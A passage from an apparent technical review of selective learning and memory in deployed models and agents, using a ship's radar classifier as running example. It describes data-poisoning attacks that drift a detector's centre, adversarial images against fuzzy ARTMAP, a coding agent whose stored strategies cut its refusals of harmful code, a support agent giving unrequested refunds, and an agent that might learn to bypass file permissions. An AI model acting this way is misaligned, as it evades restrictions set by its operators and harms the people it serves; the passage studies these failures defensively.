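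Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 2, that should equal v, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0. A token with v = 2 leaves it unchanged. A token with v = 5 produces a gradient of −6, so the memory moves to 2.6. If the next token has v = 2.6, it is not surprising, but half of the last change carries over and the memory moves to 2.9. Behrouz and colleagues included this carry-over because important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself.

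In one retrieval test, models had to find an item in a text of about 16,000 tokens. The best version of Titans succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, and three earlier designs with compressed memories never succeeded. On a different long-text test, the memory module on its own scored 92.7 percent. Its score fell to 87.1 percent without the carry-over and to 85.6 percent without the fading, so a memory that learns from everything surprising evidently also needs to forget.

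*ATLAS* (2025), which develops the same approach, notes that the system typically retains nothing it has learned once it clears its memory for a new context. The paper also argues that surprise at single tokens is a poor guide to what is worth storing, and its method measures surprise over a stretch of text instead.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, tried to make the learning last. They rebuilt a small version of Titans from the published description because Google had not released its code. The memory helped in ordinary use, for example raising a ranking score in film recommendation from 0.34 to 0.43, where 1 means that the right film always comes first. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on a large collection of news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made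 it worse. They suspect that the frozen layers, which compute the keys and values, no longer suited the changing memory. A memory that works well within one document may therefore fail to build up knowledge over months of use.

#### Surprise combined with usefulness

Song and Xin (2026), in *D-MEM*, apply surprise to an AI agent's written notes and leave the language model's weights alone. An earlier system, A-MEM, linked and revised its notes after every message in a conversation, which was slow and expensive. D-MEM first gives each message a score:

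score = utility × (surprise + 0.4), up to a maximum of 1

D-MEM scores each message using its surprise and utility. Surprise is high if the message resembles the stored notes less than recent messages did. Utility is a language model's estimate of how long the information will matter, and it is zero for passing remarks. D-MEM skips messages that score below 0.3 and files those between 0.3 and 0.7 as new notes. If a message scores 0.7 or above, D-MEM files it and also revises older notes.

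A message with a utility of 0.9 and a surprise of 0.1 scores 0.45, so D-MEM only stores it. If the same message has a surprise of 0.9, it gets the maximum score and triggers a revision. A message with a utility of 0.2 can't score above 0.28, however surprising it is. Revising old notes after a surprise is almost the reverse of what happens in ART and in Gershman and his colleagues' account of fear learning. In both, a large mismatch leaves the old memory intact.

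In a test where three quarters of the messages were filler, D-MEM used 319,000 tokens and A-MEM used 1,648,000. D-MEM also answered questions about the conversation slightly better, scoring 0.369 against 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1. D-MEM's keyword search may account for some of its higher score.

Surprise had little effect on which messages D-MEM skipped, because all the skipped messages had low utility. The utility estimates were not very good either, since D-MEM skipped 53.9 percent of genuine messages but only 43.2 percent of filler. It often discarded simple facts, such as a person's occupation. In conversations without added filler, it scored 21.6 out of 100 on questions about a single fact, compared with 44.7 for A-MEM. The separate estimate of harm that the ship's operator needs could be just as unreliable.

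### Recognition and movement

Grossberg argues that an autonomous agent needs two kinds of learning, and that ART describes only one of them. Recognition uses match learning, which ART describes, while movement control uses mismatch learning. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain subtracts the arm's present position from the target position, and the difference gives the direction and distance to move. The difference is zero when the hand arrives. The brain uses errors in reaching to adjust the settings that control the arm, and the new settings overwrite the old.

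Overwriting makes sense when the old situation won't return. If the ship's antenna ages and starts to report bearings two degrees off, the crew should correct the setting and discard the old one. But the emitter library should keep its entry for a radar that nobody has detected for years, because that radar may reappear.

A deployed software agent resembles both. When a web service changes the format of the requests it accepts, the old format becomes useless, and the agent can learn from each rejected request. The agent's knowledge of its users, and of what it is forbidden to do, is more like the emitter library, since it may matter after months without use. Mismatch learning could even be dangerous there, because a refusal to open a file the agent has no permission to read looks like any other failed request, and an agent that learned to reduce such failures might learn to get round the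 restriction. A gate that allowed learning only from matches, or only from mismatches, would therefore suit only part of what an agent learns.

### Feedback, shared weights and the chance to undo

The systems in this table learn under such different conditions that their opposite rules may both be reasonable.

| System | Learns most from | What corrects it | What changes | How errors can be undone |
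|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Confident predictions | Only its own predictions | Settings that affect every class | It restores the original weights after a collapse |
| Fuzzy ARTMAP on unlabelled pulses | Good matches | Only its own categories | Existing categories | Boxes cannot shrink |
| Titans | Surprising tokens | The text it reads | A separate memory | Old content fades, and the memory is temporary |
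| D-MEM | Surprising and useful messages | A language model's estimate of utility | Written notes, including old ones | Skipped messages stay in a short-term buffer |
| Movement control | Errors in movement | The arm's actual position | Settings for the arm | Later errors correct them |

The source of correction seems to matter most. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Mingkui Tan worked on both EATA and this paper's method, TLM, but the two filter in opposite directions. TLM filters texts by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens each time. TLM ignores texts with a perplexity below about 20 and gives the others more weight the higher their perplexity.

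The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, an open language model. The geography score measures overlap with reference answers, and the mathematics score is the share of exactly correct answers.

| Version of the model | Geography | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.245 | 0.761 |
| Adapted with EATA | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Adapted with TLM | 0.321 | 0.807 |

TLM's filter contributed little to its success. The geography score was still 0.319 without the filter, and even with it the model learned from about 95 percent of the texts. The main difference between TLM and EATA is the training signal. EATA makes the model more certain of its own output, but an uncertain output doesn't show which alternative is right. TLM trains the model to predict the user's text, so when a word surprises the model, the text supplies the word it should have predicted.

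This kind of feedback teaches the model what people write, whether or not it is true, which also gives people a way to manipulate it. Learning to predict questions improves answers only if the same updates also make correct answers more likely. Hu and colleagues checked this on 400 batches of questions and answers, and in 98.75 percent of them a small step towards predicting the questions also made the correct answers more likely. This may not hold for the ship's classifier, which could learn to predict a new emitter's next pulse perfectly and still be unable to identify whose emitter it is.

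It also matters where the learning takes place. SAR and EATA change settings that the network uses for every class, so one bad update can affect all of them. Hu and colleagues instead trained a small set of added weights. After learning new subjects this way, the model kept more of its mathematical ability than when they changed all its weights. But Di Nepi and colleagues' frozen model suggests that separate components are less useful if the rest of the system cannot use what they learn.

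An operator who can undo updates can more safely let a model learn from doubtful inputs. Lim and colleagues used resets to rescue a method that otherwise did worse than no adaptation, though the resets also discarded some useful learning. A reset works only if someone notices the damage in time. Counting predictions per class may reveal a collapse, but not that the ship's classifier had put one missile boat in the "fishing boat" category. With Fuzzy ART, the crew could undo such a mistake only if they had saved earlier copies of the templates.

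Unfamiliarity is thus a good reason not to learn from an input when a model has only its own answers to learn from and would store the result in weights it uses for everything else. When reliable corrections are available, skipping unfamiliar inputs discards the most instructive ones. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its model labels low-entropy inputs itself, and learning from them helps it retain what it knows because they resemble the original training data. It gets outside labels for selected high-entropy inputs.

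On the ship, the forty-first emitter would go to an operator if the classifier was unsure about it. But if a missile boat used a fishing-boat radar, the classifier would label it "fishing boat" with full confidence and train on that mistake without involving an operator. The crew would therefore also have to check some of the identifications that look certain.

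## Confining new learning to new components

An operator who cannot check every identification could still limit the damage from wrong ones by confining new learning to new components. The proposal's fourth premise is that this leaves old behaviour intact, so the ship's classifier could learn a forty-first emitter without getting worse at recognising the other forty.

### Freezing and learning on the same radar data

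Granger and colleagues came closest to testing this premise in their 2000 study, the one in which unlabelled pulses never improved the network. They trained fuzzy ARTMAP on 13 of 15 radar types and then presented pulses from all 15. One version stopped learning after training and flagged pulses with a low familiarity score without storing them. The other version could open new categories for flagged pulses, but every category from training kept its template. The table gives averages over 20 random choices of the 13 types.

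| | Frozen after training | Learns in new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| False alarm rate | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Correct names among accepted familiar pulses | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Number of categories | 111 | 117 |

For the version that kept learning, a false alarm is a pulse from a missing type that the network neither flags nor puts in a new category. This version accepted and correctly named about 99.4 percent of pulses from known radars (the hit rate multiplied by the accuracy), so the new categories can have taken very few pulses from the old ones.

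The network also sorted the unfamiliar pulses fairly well. Its new categories had a Rand score of 0.783, where 1 is perfect. The score is higher when a network keeps different radar types apart and lower when it splits one type among many categories.

To avoid opening a category for every flagged pulse, the researchers gave each one two chances to join a category created since training:

1. If the pulse matches any new category with a score of at least 0.8, it joins the one it matches best.
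2. Otherwise, the network compares choice scores. If the category that first won the pulse leads a new category by less than 0.05, the pulse joins the new category with the smallest gap.
3. If both tests fail, the network opens another category.

Because of these tests, six extra categories were enough on average. But a new category's template did not change when a pulse joined it, so the new categories could never expand into the regions covered by the old ones. The experiment therefore shows only that adding a few fixed templates did almost no harm, not what happens when new components keep learning.

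It also can't show how much fixing the old categories helped, because no version let them go on learning. The frozen network was already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement, and the pulses came from 16 seconds of recording, too short a time for the radars to change much. Granger and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in which learning new classes helped where detection alone did poorly, but they give no figures.

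### How a new category takes old inputs

A category can lose inputs to a smaller overlapping box even if its template never changes, as happened in the worked example. Suppose the operator freezes category 1 after its first three pulse trains and labels it "fishing boat". Its box covers frequencies from 0.2 to 0.44 and pulse lengths from 0.3 to 0.44, and |w| = 1.62. Vigilance is still 0.8.

A pulse train from a new radar arrives at (0.47, 0.43). Its match score with category 1 is 0.795, so it opens a new category. A second pulse train from the same radar, at (0.42, 0.48), scores 0.79 with category 1 and joins the new category instead. The new category's box now covers frequencies from 0.42 to 0.47 and pulse lengths from 0.43 to 0.48. Its sides add up to 0.10, so |w| = 1.90.

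The two boxes overlap at one corner, and that corner contains (0.44, 0.44), a pulse train that category 1 learned earlier. For an input inside a box, |I ∧ w| equals |w|. With α = 0.01, the choice scores are

category 1: 1.62 / (0.01 + 1.62) = 0.9939

new category: 1.90 / (0.01 + 1.90) = 0.9948

The new category scores higher and easily passes the vigilance test, so the classifier reports an unnamed emitter when the fishing boat's pulse train returns. A smaller α narrows the gap between the two scores but doesn't reverse their order.

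A designer could prevent this by checking the old categories first and letting new ones compete only for inputs that every old one rejects. All the old answers would then stay fixed, including the wrong ones. If a missile boat's pulses fell inside category 1's box, the classifier would keep labelling it a fishing boat, however many new categories it had. An operator therefore has to choose between guaranteeing that old answers stay the same and being able to correct them.

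### Corrections stored beside a language model

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, chose correction. Their method, GRACE, repairs a deployed language model's mistakes one at a time without changing its original weights. It works at a single layer of the network and needs the right answer for each mistake. For a new correction, it stores an entry with three parts:

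- The key is the list of numbers that reached the layer when the model made the mistake.
- The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which GRACE trains until the model gives the right answer.
- The radius determines how close a later input must be to the key for the replacement to apply.

When a new input arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as it did before.

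GRACE doesn't always add a new entry for a correction. Suppose every radius starts at 1 and the nearest existing key also has a radius of 1. A correction at a distance of 3 gets its own entry because the two regions would not touch. At a distance of 1.6, they would overlap. If both corrections have the same answer, GRACE expands the old radius to 2, which covers the new input. If the answers differ, it stores a second key and sets both radii to 0.8, half the distance between them.

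Such a split can undo part of an earlier correction. An input at distance 0.9 from the old key, on the side away from the new key, got the corrected answer before the split and gets the model's original answer after it. Fuzzy ART's boxes never shrink this way.

Hartvigsen and colleagues compared GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks, using the same stream of mistakes for both. The first two rows below are scores out of 1, and the last is perplexity, for which lower is better.

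| Task | Original test data, before any corrections | After GRACE | After fine-tuning | GRACE's corrections and entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1,000 corrections in 137 entries |
| Sorting US Supreme Court documents by topic | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 381 corrections in 252 entries |
| Writing biographies without invented facts | 15.98 | 15.84 | 1,449.3 | 1,392 corrections in 1,341 entries |

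GRACE did much less damage than fine-tuning in every case. But accuracy on the original court documents still fell by 18 points, even though GRACE never changed the classifier's weights. GRACE can alter an answer only when an input falls within the radius of a correction, so some of the old documents must have fallen within one. The rules for assigning topics had changed over the decades, and a correction that suited a recent case could be wrong for an older one that resembled it.

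A smaller radius would protect more of the old answers, but each correction would then apply to fewer rephrasings of the same question. Even a successful correction may leave related answers unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, GRACE changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. Separate entries make mistakes easier to undo, since the operator can inspect and delete an entry.

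### New adapters and fixed prototypes

*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes SEMA, an image classifier that adds larger components and uses a measure of unfamiliarity to determine when to add them. SEMA uses a vision transformer, a type of image network, as its base. The transformer's original weights never change, and SEMA learns instead in adapters, small networks that each add a correction to the output of one layer.

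Each adapter has a companion network, called a descriptor, that learns to reconstruct the features on which the adapter trained. The descriptor reconstructs familiar features well and unfamiliar ones badly. SEMA expresses its reconstruction error r as the number of standard deviations above the average error during training:

z = (r − average error) / standard deviation

If z exceeds a threshold for every descriptor at a layer, SEMA adds an adapter there, trains it on the new task, and then freezes it permanently. In one run with five tasks, SEMA added adapters for the first three and reused them for the other two, which resembled earlier tasks. Accuracy changed little across a broad range of thresholds.

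SEMA's tests also compare overwriting, freezing and isolating. The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly after the last task, on unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) and on varied types of images (VTAB).

| What happens to the adapters | ImageNet-A | VTAB |
|---|---|---|
| Every task retrains the same adapters | 17.6 | 43.5 |
| They stay fixed after the first task | 49.9 | 83.7 |
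| SEMA adds new ones when it detects a shift | 53.3 | 89.6 |

Most of the improvement came from not overwriting what the model had learned on the first task. Adapters added another 3 to 6 points. The version in the middle row still had to learn the names of new classes, so it was not completely frozen.

SEMA freezes its old adapters, but adding a new one still changes how much they affect the output. A component called a router gives each adapter a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If two old adapters score 2 and 0 for an image, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third adapter that also scores 2 changes the shares to 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The first adapter computes the same correction as before, but only about half as much of it reaches the output. SEMA also freezes the part of the router that scores the old adapters, but their shares still change because each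 share depends on all the scores.

Using only the highest-scoring adapter would keep the outputs from blending, but when Wang, Lu and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to 50.6 percent on ImageNet-A and 88.6 percent on VTAB. A new adapter could still outscore an old one and replace it entirely, as the smaller box did in the radar example.

SEMA's training data arrive in separate tasks, and it examines all the data for a new task before deciding whether to expand. The ship's classifier would lack this advantage, because pulses from a forty-first emitter would arrive mixed with pulses from the other forty.

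Other designs share more than a router. MARS, which Yan (2026), in *MARS*, presents, adds small adjustable units to a fixed network but retunes one classifier that serves all of them. To protect old answers, MARS stores reference points that summarise earlier data and penalises changes in the classifier's output there. Yan proves that the change in an old answer is at most of the order of

√η + Lδ/T

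Here η measures how much the output has changed at the reference points, and δ is the distance from the old input to the nearest one. L measures how steeply the classifier's output can vary, and T is a constant chosen in advance. The guarantee weakens as δ grows, so it offers little assurance about a rare old input that is far from every reference point.

#### Prototypes that never change

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes an object-recognition system that isolates new learning more strictly. It runs on Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip modelled on networks of biological neurons. A fixed network first converts each image into 1,280 numbers. The chip compares these with stored examples, called prototypes, and answers with the label of the most similar one. If no prototype is similar enough, or if the answer turns out to be wrong,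 the chip stores the current input as a new prototype and never modifies it afterwards.

In a test with 40 kinds of object and 25 short videos of each, the chip reached 90.0 percent accuracy. It took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules to classify an input and learn from it. A method that stores and rehearses old examples reached 90.8 percent on a conventional processor and used over 300 times as much energy. The most accurate method, which also models how features vary together, reached 96.2 percent. These time and energy figures exclude the fixed network that processes the images.

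Another test introduced the 40 classes one at a time, with a single video of each. Hajizada and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a class's best accuracy to its final accuracy. The chip's average drop was 0.13, against 0.65 for a network that they simply kept fine-tuning. Permanent prototypes prevented most of the forgetting, but the remaining drop is still large for a system whose stored examples never change. It must have come from newer prototypes winning images that older ones used to recognise. Hajizada and colleagues likewise attribute the gradual decline to the growing number of classes to tell apart.

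### Notes that steer a fixed language model

The new components in many AI agents are written notes, and a gate much like ART's can decide which ones to keep. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, apply such a gate to facts that a language model extracts from a conversation. SAGE converts each fact into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to every stored fact. It combines the similarities as follows:

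s = (1/κ) ln(average of exp(κ × similarity))

novelty = (1 − s) / 2

A larger κ gives more weight to the most similar facts. The score also depends on how many similar facts there are. With κ = 10 and two stored facts, a new fact with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a novelty of 0.085. If both similarities are 0.9, its novelty is 0.05.

SAGE compares each new fact's novelty with a threshold that falls as the store becomes more crowded. If the threshold is 0.20, SAGE adds a fact with a novelty of 0.225 or more and ignores one below 0.20. If the novelty is between those values, it asks a language model to merge the new fact with an existing one. In tests with eight models, 2.7 to 10.6 percent of facts fell in this middle range.

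SAGE does nearly the opposite of the proposed gate. It stores the most novel facts separately and learns nothing from the most familiar. Old facts change only in the uncertain cases, where a mistake is most likely. In the paper's example, a system confuses "flight departs at 8 am" with "meeting starts at 8 am" and so corrupts both records. Chow's rule would send such doubtful cases to a person. Keeping the two facts apart may also be safer than merging them, since *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents did better when they could keep separate episodes than when they had to consolidate them.

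The main benefit of SAGE is lower cost. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, writing memories for a set of long conversations cost $0.36, compared with $1.24 for Mem0, a system that uses a language model to decide what to do with every batch of facts. SAGE's answers to questions about the conversations scored slightly lower on average than Mem0's, 52.2 against 53.5 out of 100, and clearly lower on questions about time, 35.4 against 42.7. SAGE can also discard a new fact because it resembles a different one, and it cannot delete outdated facts.

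#### Competition for retrieval

Adding a note leaves a language model's weights and its other notes unchanged, but the agent may then retrieve the new note in place of an old one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that external memory moves the stability-plasticity dilemma to retrieval. *Memento-Skills* (2026) expresses the agent's behaviour as a formula, which in words is

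probability of an action = sum over all notes of (probability of retrieving the note × probability that the model takes the action after reading it)

If a model's weights are fixed, changing its store of notes can change how likely it is to retrieve a given note, but not how likely it is to act correctly after retrieving that note in a given situation. Suppose an agent always retrieves the same note for a certain task and then acts correctly 90 percent of the time. Someone adds a second note, which the agent retrieves in 60 percent of cases and which leads to the correct action only 30 percent of the time. The agent's success rate falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54 percent.

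Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the effect with three agents that used the same fixed model, GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to copy the stored result, whether or not it was right. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully under four policies for adding records to its memory.

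| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks with a verified good result | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

All three agents performed worse when every task was added to memory than they did with a fixed memory, although the network agent's decline was tiny. They performed better than with a fixed memory when only verified results were added. Separate storage did not protect the agents from poor records, and access to the right answers helped most. A deployed agent often lacks these answers, and using a language model in their place gave worse results than a fixed memory on the driving task.

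New notes can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to their content. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent summarise useful strategies from three rounds of software repair, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests when it had no stored strategies, but only 54.4 percent when the strategies were in its prompt. Nobody had attacked the memory, and the model's weights were the same in both tests. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of the extra text about coding.

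In another of their examples, a customer-service agent's records link refunds with good ratings, and the agent starts offering refunds that customers haven't requested. The records may all be accurate, but they lead to bad behaviour because they show what pleased customers and omit what the refunds cost the company.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52 percent of these failures, the agent followed a particular stored item, which was usually wrong. The rest had other causes, so checking each new note for errors would not be enough to preserve old behaviour.

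Even a correct note can mislead an agent if it applies to a different situation. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes lasting updates, which an agent should adopt, from temporary exceptions, which should not change its established behaviour. If the ship's crew correctly recorded that a coastal radar was using an unusual frequency during a two-day exercise, the note should not affect identifications the following week. A similarity score does not distinguish between the two kinds of note. Grouping notes by task type can help, and *LifeMem* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced the harm later learning did to earlier tasks.

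### The cost of more components

Isolation adds new components instead of changing old ones. Their number grows more slowly when different inputs can share a component. GRACE needed only 137 entries for 1,000 corrections to factual questions, because many of the questions were rephrasings with the same answer. It needed nearly one entry per correction for the biographies, where each corrected sentence was unique. With about 4,500 entries, a small language model ran 1.32 times slower than without GRACE. The delay did not increase as entries accumulated, because the hardware could compare an input with all of them at once. It can do so only while the entries fit in the available memory.

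The Loihi 2 learner's strict isolation has the same drawback. Because it can't adjust a prototype, it needs about twice as many as a version that can. The chip in the tests had room for 300. Each prototype also connects to every other one, so that the first to respond can silence the rest, and the number of connections grows with the square of the number of prototypes. Three hundred prototypes need about 90,000 connections, and 3,000 would need about nine million. Hajizada and colleagues expect this to exceed the chip's limits and propose routing the signals through a central hub instead. Accepting looser matches could also reduce the number of prototypes, but the looser setting they used on the chip already accounts for most of its 3-point accuracy gap behind the original algorithm.

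A statistical test might prevent needless growth. MARS counts how many of the last 20 inputs its router assigned with enough confidence and calculates a lower confidence limit for the true proportion. It adds a unit if that limit is below a required level. Yan states that no more than 5 percent of tests will add a unit when the true proportion meets the requirement. The test does not guarantee this, because a lower limit of this kind is designed to fall below the true proportion about 95 percent of the time. A router that only just met the requirement would therefore usually trigger an expansion. If 18 of 20 inputs pass, for example, the observed proportion is 90 percent but the lower limit is about 74 percent. Requiring the upper limit to be below the required level would control false expansions, but MARS would respond more slowly when it did need a new unit.

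Storing an agent's notes takes few resources, but reading them uses many tokens. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) found that even simple retrieval methods used 4.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens as an agent without memory, for modest gains. A crowded store also makes good notes harder to find. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested an agent on simulated household tasks and made three quarters of the new entries useless distractors. In a memory that kept everything, the distractors reduced the share of relevant entries among the top five results from 20.2 to 12.4 percent. They closely resembled the agent's queries, so ranking by similarity did not remove them. In a memory that regularly deleted its lowest-scoring entries, the share barely changed, from 16.9 to 16.6 percent. Without distractors, Reddy found no clear difference between the ways of limiting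 memory.

Deletion can even improve accuracy if the system can accurately identify which records have been useful. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the health-records agent rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. When they used verified answers to judge those results, deletion cut the memory from 1,012 records to 248 and raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.9 percent. When they used a language model as the judge, deleting records that seemed unhelpful lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

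However, a system that deletes components to make room no longer preserves its old behaviour. Deleting the least-used components would remove rare emitters from the ship's library.

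## Slow drift and deliberate manipulation

The proposal's fifth premise is that the gate still works under drift and deception. Both are difficult for a gate that learns to handle, because every input it accepts can change what it will accept next.

### An emitter that creeps across the scale

Suppose the ship's receiver measures only carrier frequency. Vigilance is 0.8, so no box can be wider than 0.2. An emitter starts at 0.10, and its frequency rises by 0.05 with each pulse train until the seventeenth arrives at 0.90.

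The first pulse train opens category 1, which absorbs the next four. At 0.30, the category's box is exactly 0.2 wide and the match score is 0.80. Extending the box to 0.35 would make it 0.25 wide and lower the match score to 0.75, so the sixth pulse train opens category 2 instead. More categories open at 0.60 and 0.85.

The creep cannot extend category 1 beyond 0.30. One edge of its box always stays at 0.10, so the vigilance test measures the signal's total movement since the category opened, however small the steps. But the system as a whole has still learned the entire range, and the crew's screen shows four emitters when there is only one. If the crew give each new category the same name as the previous one because the signal has barely moved, the label "fishing boat" will still end up at 0.90.

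A stricter rule would freeze learning as soon as an input requires a new category. Learning would stop at 0.35, after five pulse trains, and the network would ignore the other twelve. But an enemy who only needs to reach 0.30 would never trigger the freeze, and could get there in one step. When category 1 is still a single point at 0.10, one pulse train at 0.30 expands its box to the maximum size.

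The example also depends on having only one feature. With ten features, nine of them constant, the same emitter could creep from 0.10 to 0.90 inside category 1, because the limit applies only to the sum of the category's side lengths. Its match score at the end would still be 0.92. Raising vigilance to 0.98 would restore the limit of 0.2, but the ordinary scatter in all ten features would then have to fit within that limit.

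### A gate whose centre moves

Other gates store a centre that follows the average of the inputs they accept. Suppose such a gate accepts any input within 0.2 of its centre, then moves the centre a quarter of the way towards that input. The distance between the creeping emitter and the centre grows at first but never quite reaches 0.2, so the gate accepts all seventeen pulse trains.

| Rule | Pulse trains learned | What it accepts as the original emitter at the end | Still recognises 0.10? |
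|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy ART | 17 | 0.10 to 0.30, with three more categories above | Yes |
| Freeze at the first new category | 5 | 0.10 to 0.30 | Yes |
| Moving centre | 17 | About 0.55 to 0.95 | No |

The moving centre has followed the emitter and no longer records where it started, much as gradual extinction led rats to revise an old fear memory. A moving centre limits how fast a signal can drift, whereas a box limits how far. Here, the gate accepts any steady drift of up to 0.05 per pulse train. At 0.06, it would reject the emitter after seven steps.

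In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can shift the range of inputs that a gate of this kind accepts. Their detector averages the normal traffic it has seen on a computer network and raises an alarm when an input is more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that average. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector keeps updating the average, but only with inputs it has accepted.

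The analysis assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius never changes. The attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add new inputs but not alter stored ones. They aim to move the centre until the detector accepts a particular harmful input. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as D, the distance the centre has moved towards that input, measured in radii.

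An accepted input lies at most one radius from the centre. In an average over n inputs, it can therefore move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. If the detector remembers everything, n keeps growing and each new input counts for less. After i hostile inputs, starting from n clean ones,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially in this case. But a detector that remembers everything also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate change, so in practice designers use a window of fixed size. The steps then stop shrinking, and an attacker who supplies all the inputs can reach

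D = i/n

The table gives the number of hostile inputs needed when n is 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre | Detector remembers everything | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | At least 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | At least 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | At least 147,400 | 5,000 |

The attacker makes essentially the same straight-line progress whether the detector discards its oldest stored input or a random one. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the attacker also advanced in a straight line against a rule that replaces the stored input most similar to the new one, and did so faster when the data had more dimensions. They had expected this rule to do better because it should keep the window varied, but with enough dimensions it was less secure than keeping a running average.

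In an earlier version of the paper (2010), they also tried the attack on recorded web traffic. The detector had learned from 250 normal requests and used the replacement rule just described. For each of 20 known types of attack on web servers, the attacker needed fewer than 90 hostile requests, at most 35 percent of the number used for training. The harmful requests lay only just outside the detector's boundary, so the centre did not have to move far.

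### Limits that come from outside the gate

These figures assume that the attacker supplies every input. Normal traffic usually keeps arriving too, and pulls the centre back. Suppose a fraction ν of the inputs is hostile. The hostile inputs push the centre outwards at a rate proportional to ν, and the normal ones pull it back at a rate proportional to (1 − ν)D. The two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

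On average, the attacker cannot get beyond this point, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 radii when the attacker's share of the traffic is 5 percent, and a full radius when it is 50 percent. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the 20 types of attack would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of all traffic to succeed. In simulation, the attack with the predicted minimum of 15.2 percent failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16.

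Such a share would be hard to obtain on a busy website. It could be much easier at sea, where a ship may detect few emitters for hours and a single hostile transmitter can supply most of the pulses near one category. The calculation also assumes that normal inputs stay centred where they began and so always pull the category's centre back to the right place. If the fishing boat's radar is drifting, its pulses no longer do this.

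The formula has another weakness, which Kloft and Laskov address directly. As the centre moves, some normal inputs fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling it back, and the attack speeds up. The remedy is to watch the false alarm rate, meaning the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a chosen level α, the operator restores an earlier safe state and temporarily switches off learning. The average displacement then stays below

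(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this is about 0.058 radii, barely more than before. In their tests, 0.5 percent was high enough to avoid needless alarms from a detector that usually rejected 0.1 percent of normal requests.

This rule freezes learning when the gate rejects more of the inputs that ought to pass, which suggests that the gate itself has moved. The proposal instead freezes learning in response to a single strange input. To measure the rise in rejections reliably, the operator needs enough inputs known to be normal. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, and using it only once the false alarm rate is clear. A ship could do the same with pulses from identified friendly vessels, but its model would then learn a day late.

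Fuzzy ART limits the size of a box even if every input is hostile, so it doesn't need an assumption about what share of the inputs the attacker controls. But boxes cannot shrink, so normal inputs never undo the damage, whereas with a moving centre they do.

### When manipulated inputs match better than ordinary ones

An attacker can also alter an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the stored categories. Cairns and colleagues tested this on fuzzy ARTMAP with four datasets of small images. In the strongest test, the attacker knew everything about the model and could change each pixel by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

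Manipulation succeeded on 89 to 100 percent of the images that an undefended classifier had first labeled correctly, depending on the dataset. Attackers who could not see the model's internals succeeded less often. On one dataset they succeeded at most 28 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for attackers who could. Higher vigilance helped, but these results already come from a vigilance of 0.9.

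For the USPS collection of handwritten digits, the average match score was 0.997 for ordinary images and 0.987 for manipulated ones. Both are far above 0.9, so the ordinary vigilance test would accept a typical image of either kind. A separate, stricter threshold might still separate the two.

Cairns and colleagues used the AUC (also called the AUROC) to measure how well the match score separated manipulated images from ordinary ones. The AUC is the probability that a random manipulated image has a lower match score than a random ordinary one. On the undefended model it was 0.72, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

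They then tried to strengthen the classifier by training it on manipulated images with the correct labels. In the selective version, the network learned only from the manipulated images it had misclassified, which reversed the order of the match scores.

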